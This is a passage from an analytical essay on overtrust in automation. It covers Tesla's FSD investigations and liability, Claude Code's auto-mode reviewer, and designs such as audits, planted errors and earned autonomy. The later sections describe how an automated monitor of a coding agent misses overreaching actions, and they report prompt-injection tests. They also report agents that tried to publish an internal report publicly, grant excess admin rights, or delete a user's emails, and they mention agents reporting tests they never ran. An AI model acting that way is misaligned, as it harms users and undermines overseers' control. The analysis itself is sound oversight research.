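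Musk said Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics before allowing texting, but those statistics come from drivers whom the car required to watch the road. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Rogelberg that safety assessments of the technology stop applying once drivers are free to text. If FSD made 2 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles and attentive drivers caught 95% of them, there would be 0.1 crashes per 100,000 miles. If drivers who text caught only half, the same software would have 1 crash per 100,000 miles, ten times as many.

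The regulator had already objected to such messages. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, asked Tesla about a function that would suggest FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She wrote that it could encourage overreliance and imply that FSD was safe without continuous monitoring. She also cited two public statements from that August, that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that there would be fewer "nags", the system's reminders to pay attention.

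Tesla had loosened its monitoring before. InsideEVs reports that in July 2023 the regulator demanded information about an Autopilot setting that let people drive for long periods without a prompt to move the wheel. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars that year to better ensure that drivers paid attention, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In 2024, an update changed FSD's warning of poor camera visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter warning may work just as well, since drivers can learn to ignore frequent false alarms, but the regulator has asked Tesla what evidence it had for the change.

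### The federal investigations

Two investigations are relevant to whether drivers can supervise FSD properly even if they try. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concerns glare, fog and dust, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras' view was poor, or warned the driver only just before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected the outcome of three of the nine.

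In March 2026 the regulator upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A missing warning can deprive the driver of a chance to act, and on trips where nothing happens it can give the driver the impression that the car had a clear view.

The other investigation concerns traffic violations, mostly running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. The regulator wants to know whether FSD makes some manoeuvres too suddenly for a driver to prevent them. If it does, even a driver with perfectly calibrated trust could not supervise it safely. Electrek (2026) reports that the count had risen to 80 violations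 by December 2025. Tesla repeatedly asked for more time to answer, and NHTSA (2026) eventually gave it until 13 April to submit part of its response.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla about its public statements on FSD. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists 15 statements by Tesla and Musk, including the reply about texting. In another, Musk shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks about taking a nap while FSD drives. NHTSA asks whether each statement implies more capability than the system has, and which activities Tesla considers acceptable at the wheel. It also asks a question about calibrated trust, namely how well customers' understanding of FSD in poor visibility matches what the system can do.

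Tesla's answers to these questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight others, including one on how FSD keeps drivers engaged. The public may never see the answers, since Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

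According to BC FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, Tesla's usual defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. In a separate lawsuit, buyers accuse the company of making false promises about self-driving. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla argues there is no proof that all the buyers saw the statement at issue.

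Nobody has measured how much Tesla's messages raised trust or reduced checking either, which weakens the case that they drive the loop. In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos show that such misuse happens, but not how often or why. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on federal crash records so heavily redacted that it is doubtful how much the public can learn from them.

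### Who paid for a death in Florida

A jury divided the loss from one crash between a supplier and a user. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

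In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the damages at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver, McGee, had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

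Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla maintains that the car had no design defect, according to CBT News, while the plaintiffs' lawyer says the company misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to void the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports.

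The outcome will determine how much of the harm Tesla pays for. The $42.6 million is its 33% share of about $129 million in total harm.

| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| The court voids the verdict | $0 | 0% |
| Compensation only | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $170 million | 132% |
| The verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |

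It can be reasonable for a supplier to pay more than the harm in one case if many similar cases never lead to a payment. If only one harmful crash in three led to a payment, the supplier would have to pay three times the harm each time to cover the full harm. But if Tesla usually settles such claims for close to their value, the same award would make it more cautious than the harm warrants. Insurance Journal notes that the earlier lawsuits over its self-driving features ended without a trial, and settlement amounts are often secret.

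Even the full $243 million verdict is small compared with the revenue that FSD could bring in. If all 1.74 million subscribers at the end of September paid $99 a month, Tesla would take in that much in about six weeks. It takes longer in practice because the subscriber count includes owners who paid upfront. More verdicts like this one are a larger threat, since Electrek estimates that the lawsuits Tesla faces could cost it up to $14.5 billion.

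Business groups have taken Tesla's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. An insurers' association co-signed its brief. Insurers cover businesses that juries could hold liable, although motor insurers might seem to gain when carmakers pay more of the cost of crashes. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems failed in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

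### A new default for coding agents

Anthropic responded directly to usage data when it changed Claude Code's default. Announcing the change in August 2026, the company cited the 97% approval rate and the finding that paid testers missed most dangerous commands. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The share of users with a standing rule that allows some of these commands was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

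Anthropic took these habits as evidence that prompts were not protecting people, rather than that users' trust was justified. It replaced the user's approval with an automated reviewer, which gave the agent more autonomy but kept some supervision. For some users, supervision became stricter. If a programmer had allowed every Python command, which in practice permits almost anything, auto mode sets that rule aside and reviews the commands.

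The company also had commercial reasons. It wrote that auto mode makes its models more practical for tasks that run for hours, and that business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how many contained errors.

More autonomous work also means more chances for harm. In the trial, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the reviewer let through 116. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode to do as much harm as before. If real users caught half of the dangerous commands, instead of the testers' 13.6%, the agent would have to attempt four and a half times as many. A 25% rise in output is far smaller than either increase.

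Large organisations and customers who use the models through cloud services at first had to opt in to the new default. This exemption was meant to be temporary, and Anthropic said it would give administrators time to review the change. In October the company extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and small-team plans, and promised to email administrators of large organisations before changing theirs. Individual users therefore got the new default first, although they seldom have anyone to assess such a change for them.

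Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure. Unlike Musk's reply about texting, this advice is consistent with the company's other instructions. But to follow it, users must recognise a risky change in advance and switch modes, after weeks in which the product required little attention. They may also miss useful evidence of how close the agent came to a mistake, because when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way by itself.

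OpenAI's Codex instead relies on its sandbox by default and offers the reviewing agent as an option. A sandbox works without anyone having to judge whether an action is wise, but it can't prevent bad edits to the files inside it. Agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin can also work alone and submit a pull request for review at the end. This means fewer interruptions, but the reviewer may see only the resulting code and not what the agent did along the way.

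In a comparison commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents read. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewing agent. This is weak evidence about the reviewers because most of the gap comes from the models. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time on Sol. OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate by about 70%, while Anthropic's had almost no successful attacks left to stop. OpenAI has since released a new version.

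### When the supplier's choice suits the user

A supplier and its users want much the same thing when errors are easy to notice and the person who chose the product bears the losses and can easily switch to another. An agent that kept breaking programs, for example, would soon lose customers. Their interests also align when the supplier relies on the product itself. Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, so some of the errors the reviewer misses harm Anthropic too.

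The supplier's push for autonomy can also help users who trust a product too little. In Gao and Lee's model, someone with low expectations may never try a good product, even though using it is the only way to learn that it is good. Turning the product on by default gives them the evidence they lacked, provided they can see its mistakes.

Interests diverge when errors stay hidden or harm other people, like the couple in Key Largo. They can also diverge when one default has to serve very different users. A programmer building a personal website benefits from fewer prompts, but one who maintains a hospital's database may need those prompts. A supplier that chooses the best default for its average user may serve the second programmer badly, even if it doesn't want to exploit anyone.

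Liability can also make a supplier too cautious. Suppose that removing a check saves a user $300 and causes $180 of harm to others, for a net gain of $120. A supplier that can charge for only half of that saving earns $150. If it must pay for all of the harm, it loses $30, so it keeps the check. In Tesla's appeal, the three states similarly argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Whether that argument applies to Autopilot depends on how much harm the system prevents, which the available crash data can't establish.

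## Ways a product can limit autonomy when trust runs ahead

Designers cannot measure a user's trust directly, so they record behavior that tends to go with it, such as where a driver is looking or how fast a programmer approves commands. A throttle is a rule that reduces or withholds autonomy when this behavior suggests that the user is checking too little. Other designs leave autonomy unchanged and try to correct what the user believes or get them to start checking again.

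### Attention as a condition of use

Many cars keep partial automation on only while the driver seems to be paying attention. A camera follows the driver's eyes and a sensor detects hands on the wheel. If the driver looks away or lets go for too long, the system gives warnings, then slows the car or switches off. This ties delegation to checking, because drivers who stop watching the road soon lose the help.

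Two sets of standards say how quickly this should happen. UN Regulation No 171, which is on EUR-Lex, governs such systems in Europe. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets out the tests that the American institute uses to rate them. The table gives the latest time for each step after a driver looks away, under the UN rule's original text and the IIHS tests:

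| Step | UN rule | IIHS tests |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stronger alert | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Order to take over | 13 seconds | None |
| Car begins to slow or stop | 18 seconds | 35 seconds |

At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 170 metres in 5 seconds and 600 metres in 18. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, cites a 2006 study in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study predates cars that steer themselves, so the added risk may be lower when a system holds the lane. Even so, the UN rule allows glances more than twice that long before the first alert.

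The UN rule also lets a carmaker count a driver as attentive again after the driver looks back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would be watching the road 4% of the time. Carmakers must address repeated glances, such as by requiring a longer look back, but they can choose the method.

To rate a system, IIHS engineers cover the camera, look down, take their hands off the wheel or hold a foam block the size of a phone. Of the first 14 systems, one earned an acceptable rating, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, sounded an alert after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Two Genesis systems took no emergency action no matter how long the driver ignored them. In each category, at least one system did well, so IIHS concluded that the fixes already existed.

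The ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* cover only systems from model years 2021 to 2024, and the two Tesla versions predate a recall that changed their software. A good rating also shows only that a driver would get a warning in time. It doesn't measure how drivers respond to the warning.

The best evidence on attention reminders is the month-long Autopilot trial, in which drivers learned to silence them while paying less attention. IIHS calls escalating reminders "very effective" at changing behaviour, but much of the change was that people nudged the wheel more promptly. IIHS adds that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. A driver-facing camera should be harder to get around by nudging the wheel, though a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

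### The exemptions that Tesla sought

The UN rule also sets a milder limit. While a warning about inattention is showing, the system may keep the car in its lane but must not start a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The driver loses some automation without having to take over suddenly.

Tesla asked European regulators for five exemptions from the rule so that it could offer FSD there:

- FSD may start manoeuvres itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
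- It may do the same on other roads.
- It may start manoeuvres whatever the driver's state, even during a warning.
- It may corner harder than the rule allows.
- It may exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the traffic.

The third request would remove the gentler limit on autonomy. To support it, Tesla reports that only 0.6% of FSD's 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a prompt for the driver to look at the road. But if drivers are so rarely inattentive, blocking those manoeuvres would inconvenience them very little, and 0.6% is still about 3 million lane changes. A better argument for the exemption would be that delaying a manoeuvre is sometimes dangerous, for example when a lane is about to end.

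The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. According to RDW, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately, and drivers who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily lose access to the system. The Finnish regulator Traficom (2026) calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's primary means of managing risk. It also notes that to take over, the driver must first reach for a wheel that may be turning.

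ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks how the car can tell that a driver's hands are free if one of them is holding a phone. It also asks how RDW assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed, so outsiders can't easily find the answers.

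Early results are encouraging but leave the second question open. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. That is only about 600 kilometres per car, and drivers' habits may take longer to change. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should help RDW notice any such change.

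Regulators can also limit autonomy for everyone at once. Drivers could originally set FSD to go up to 50% over the detected speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10%. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says EU countries may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December. If they authorise it, the Commission must adapt EU rules over about two years, according to Traficom, and every carmaker could then use the same exemptions.

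The UN rule is also changing. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes amendments that let systems start manoeuvres themselves, hands-free on motorways and with the driver's hands on the wheel elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs records that, in the working party that adopted the draft, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. A stronger limit, such as better driver monitoring, can thus be used to justify more autonomy, in which case drivers may end up no more attentive overall.

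### Handing the job back at intervals

Another way to keep people checking is to make them do the job themselves now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants did three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment, with an automated system handling the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group took over that task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants never did.

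All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The version for poor monitors withdraws automation only from people whose checking has fallen below a standard. The researchers could apply that standard because they knew when the automation had failed, but a product often lacks that information.

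The experiment followed participants for less than an hour after the manual period, so it can't show how often they would need to take over again during months of use. Timing also matters more outside a simulator, because a car that returned control at a random moment might give it to a driver who was looking at a phone. A coding agent can safely hand back a task at almost any time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted work for another reason: people lose the skill to judge an agent's work if they never do it themselves.

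However, doing the job by hand doesn't show users how often the automation makes mistakes. A programmer who writes every twentieth function may stay good at spotting errors and still believe the agent makes hardly any.

### Planted errors

Airports test screeners' checking more directly. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Since the airport knows where every fake weapon is, it can measure how many its screeners miss.

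Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. They suggest that an employer could respond to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. A product could also switch off auto-approve. The method used in the trial with paid testers is a way to plant errors safely. Anthropic explains that only the text of the permission prompt changed, so approving the dangerous command never ran it.

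A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a user has missed. Suppose it plants 20 errors among an agent's edits and the programmer catches 6, or 30%. If he also catches 15 real errors, the agent probably made about 50, and he missed about 35 of them. The estimate is rough, because with so few planted errors his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but obvious mistakes may be easier to invent than subtle ones.

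Planting test errors might also keep people alert, since searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But if an agent gets 1% of its edits wrong, planting one error per 100 edits only raises the share of bad edits to about 2%, which is still rare. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback are more practical. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that such practice helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again.

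Testing users with planted errors has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording how well employees check an agent's work is a form of surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. Employees who know this may concentrate on spotting the tests. Planted errors will also make an agent look worse than it is unless users learn which errors were real. The method is hardly usable in cars, because a carmaker can't responsibly make a car swerve to see whether the driver reacts.

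### Audits that the user sees

Random audits are meant to keep users from trusting an agent more just because they haven't noticed its errors. A second person, or a more thorough program, checks a random sample of the agent's work, and the product shows the user what share of the sample was wrong. The user then doesn't have to judge the agent by only the errors they happened to notice.

The audit must be large enough to be informative. If an agent gets 5% of its edits wrong, 20 audited edits will contain no errors 36% of the time. Showing the user this clean record would encourage the excess trust the audit should prevent. With 100 audited edits, the chance of a clean record falls below 1%. An auditor who finds only 60% of the errors would report an error rate of 3% instead of 5%, however many edits they examined. And if the supplier runs the audit, it has a reason to choose easy tasks.

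Users may also respond too weakly to audit results, as people did in the experiment with grammar, travel and picture tasks. A product might do better to explain what the results mean for the user, for example that 5 in 100 database changes were wrong, so reading them is worth the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest auditing the agent's reports by comparing its summaries with the raw record of what it did. That would catch an agent that reports tests it never ran. A product might also do harm by showing programmers that their colleagues approve 97% of commands, given the effect of social proof in Biswas's simulation.

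### Cues and forced reflection

Some designs prompt users to reconsider when they seem to be relying on automation too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested one with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. For each inspection, participants could rely on the drone's automatic system or inspect the road manually. The automatic system became less reliable in bad weather. When a participant kept relying on it although manual inspection would have been better, the software classified this as too much trust and presented a simple cue. The cues significantly improved trust calibration in people who trusted the drone too much.

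This method infers overtrust from behaviour, without a questionnaire. But the software needs information on how reliable the automation is at that moment and how good the user is. The researchers could set the drone's reliability themselves. In some of the crashes that the American regulator reviewed, however, FSD failed to detect that its cameras' view was poor, so it couldn't have given the driver a cue about it.

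Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead tested designs that slow every user down. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people made choices about food with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to ask for the suggestion, or had to wait for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, than when they were shown the suggestion and explanation straight away.

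People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a supplier that copies them may annoy its customers. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Unfortunately, the experiments on AI-assisted puzzles suggest that these people are already more likely to accept wrong answers.

A later test with a language model was less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) asked 400 people to answer law-school reasoning questions or estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, saw the model's advice with one of three interventions, and answered again. The interventions reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more good advice, so appropriate reliance generally did not improve.

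All these experiments presented one decision at a time, but an agent may ask for approval 200 times in a day, and a 30-second wait for each would add 100 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" only when the stakes are high. Even then, users could learn to type a stock answer, much as the Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

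### Autonomy earned task by task

A product could also tie autonomy to the agent's record. It would require approval for every task at first, and drop that requirement for each kind of task only after an audit showed few enough errors. This acts on the link from trust to delegation, since the user's impression no longer decides how much the agent may do. Because each kind of task would have its own record, writing good documentation wouldn't qualify the agent to work on a database without approval.

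The evidence for this design is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that checking is worthwhile when more than 2% of actions are wrong. The table compares two rules for letting the agent work unchecked, by how often agents of different quality would pass:

| True error rate | No errors in 149 audited actions | At most 4 errors in 500 audited actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 1% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 89% |

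An agent that still needs checking seldom passes either test. The longer test is much less likely to fail a good agent, but it requires over three times as many audits, which may be impractical for a task that comes up twice a week.

Audits must continue after the agent passes, or there will be little evidence on which to demote it. Suppose an update raises its error rate to 10%, and only 1 in 100 errors is noticed without an audit. On average, the agent would complete 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, before anyone noticed a problem. Auditing 1 action in 20 would reveal an error after about 200 actions, 20 of them wrong. Demoting an agent after a single error would be too harsh, though, since even good agents make some.

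The categories matter as much as the threshold. Claude Code already lets users turn off prompts for commands they choose, without an audit. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A perfect record on harmless Python programs isn't evidence that it's safe to allow one that deletes a database.

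### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can stop when it is unsure instead of relying on the user to notice which actions are risky. This directs the user's attention to the actions most likely to be wrong. Agents already do this fairly often. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

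Questions help only if the agent asks about the edits that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 edits and asks about 100 of the edits, which contain 25 of the errors. Checking one of those edits is five times as likely to find an error as checking a random one. But the other 900 edits still contain 25 errors, or 2.8%, so they are also worth checking at the earlier costs of 40 cents a check and $20 an error. A user who assumes that the agent got those 900 edits right will miss these errors.

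Some evidence suggests that people take an AI's expressed doubt into account. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Vaguer phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

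An agent that asks too often brings back the approval fatigue it should prevent. The user's instruction to ask first can also get lost, as it did when OpenClaw compressed its record of the conversation and began deleting Summer Yue's emails. A rule in the software around the model that blocks deletion until the user agrees would still apply if the model lost that instruction.

### An automated reviewer in place of prompts

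In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model handles most approvals. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can check and undo them later. The second model reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The review has two stages. First, a quick filter decides whether to allow or block each action, and it leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the share of overreaching actions that slipped through rose from 6.6% to 17%, which the designers accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

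The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the results of those actions, because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but took a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for a drastic step.

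At Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that, after an upload failed, was about to publish an internal report on a public site. It stopped another from granting full administrative control when the task required only read access to billing.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after its reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends. This limit responds to signs that the agent is misbehaving, not to signs that the user trusts it too much. False alarms should seldom trigger it, since at the measured rate it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to produce 20 blocks. But it can trigger too late to stop every overreaching action. If the reviewer has an independent 83% chance of catching each one, an agent that attempts three in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

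Returning to manual approval also leaves the decision to someone who may not have looked at the agent's work for hours. They may pay attention because the interruption is rare, but they will still have to work out what the agent was doing, which takes longer than if they had been following along.

### Who checks the reviewer?

An automated reviewer catches far more than inattentive people did in Anthropic's trial, but users must still judge how reliable the reviewer is, and they see its successes much more easily than its failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer blocks 89. If 1 in 10 of the misses is discovered, a user who reads the log will see 89 blocks and hear of about one miss. The reviewer will seem to catch 99% of dangerous actions when it catches 89%.

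The user could then give the agent riskier work, repeating the original loop with trust in the reviewer instead of trust in the product. Users may also trust the reviewer to do things it was never meant to do. It doesn't examine ordinary edits inside a project, so a security hole in the code can pass without any review.

The remedies are the same ones that apply to people. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, plant artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, it missed 7% of them overall, down from 12%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is not an estimate of how much the reviewer misses in daily use.

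Only the supplier or an outside tester can run such tests on a large scale. A single user would wait a long time to see enough dangerous actions to judge the reviewer, so their trust in it has to depend mainly on published results.

### What the EU's AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

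Awareness is a modest standard, since some students in the life-support simulation followed the aid's wrong diagnosis despite being warned. A supplier could use planted errors or forced reflection to meet Article 14, but the Act doesn't prescribe any particular design or set a minimum rate at which people must catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them.

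The article also doesn't cover most of the products discussed here. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, and a coding agent is not usually a high-risk system under the Act. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so the article would apply to recruiters like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

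## When a limit on autonomy is worth its cost

Forcing people to check an agent's work pays only when errors are common enough and people catch enough of them. In the running example, a check costs $0.40 and finds 9 errors in 10, and an error that gets through costs $20. The programmer's costs per 1,000 actions then depend on the agent's true error rate:

| True error rate | Check nothing | Check everything | Saving from a duty to check |
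|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 3% | $600 | $460 | $140 |
| 2% | $400 | $440 | −$40 |
| 1% | $200 | $420 | −$220 |

The two policies cost the same at an error rate of about 2.2%. A permanent rule to check therefore suits an agent whose error rate stays above that. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the rule would go from saving $500 to costing an extra $220.

### A forced share of checks or a small audit

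A product could instead make the programmer check only some of the actions, in the hope that he notices how often the agent fails and starts checking the rest. If he reads silence as success, this takes a lot of checks. At a true error rate of 5%, he notices errors in more than 2% of all actions only if he checks more than 37.5% of them:

0.05 × [0.9 × v + 0.1 × (1 − v)] > 0.02, so v > 0.375

If the product requires him to check 30% of actions, he notices an error rate of 1.7%, sees no reason to check more, and pays $850 per 1,000 actions for as long as the rule lasts. If it requires 40%, he notices 2.1%, starts checking everything, and pays $500 per 1,000 from then on. The share the product must require to get him to check everything rises as the agent improves. At a true error rate of 3%, where checking everything still saves him money, that share is 71%.

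An audit can correct his belief for much less. Checking a random 5% of the actions takes 50 checks, costs $20 and finds about two errors. If the product reports these errors as a share of the audited actions, he sees a rate of about 4.5%, which is what his own checks would find. If it instead adds them to the errors he has noticed and divides by all 1,000 actions, he sees 0.7% and carries on as before.

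But 50 checks give only a rough estimate, since two errors are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. Such an audit also has a 34% chance of finding no more than one error, which would leave the programmer below his 2% threshold. Pooling four such audits costs $80 and cuts that risk to about 5%.

Even good agents need some checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm an agent's steps. It suggests that as errors become rarer, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust calibrated.

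### When people check badly

All these figures assume a check finds 9 errors in 10. At a 5% error rate, a $0.40 check must find at least 40% of errors to be worth making, and people often find fewer.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. The next table puts some of these catch rates into the running example:

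| Who checks | Errors caught | Cost of checking all 1,000 actions at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer in the example | 90% | $500 |
| Advanced programmers in the experiment | 57% | $829 |
| All programmers in the experiment | 39% | $1,006 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | $1,264 |
| Nobody | 0% | $1,000 |

With people as inattentive as the testers, compulsory prompts would cost $264 more than no checking. They would save money only if the agent got more than about 15% of its actions wrong. This comparison slightly overstates the cost of careless checking, because approving a command in five seconds uses about 7 cents of someone's time, not 40. But a prompt that interrupts other work can still take half a minute, even if the click is quick.

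High stakes can justify even a poor check, unless a better one is already in place. In Anthropic's trial, the testers stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed. If each dangerous command could do $20,000 of damage, adding a similar human check to the automated reviewer would be worth $0.40 per command only if more than about 1 command in 285 was dangerous.

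*READY or Not* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents in business. It compares policies for deciding which cases an agent should pass to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% increased the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

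### The case for limits

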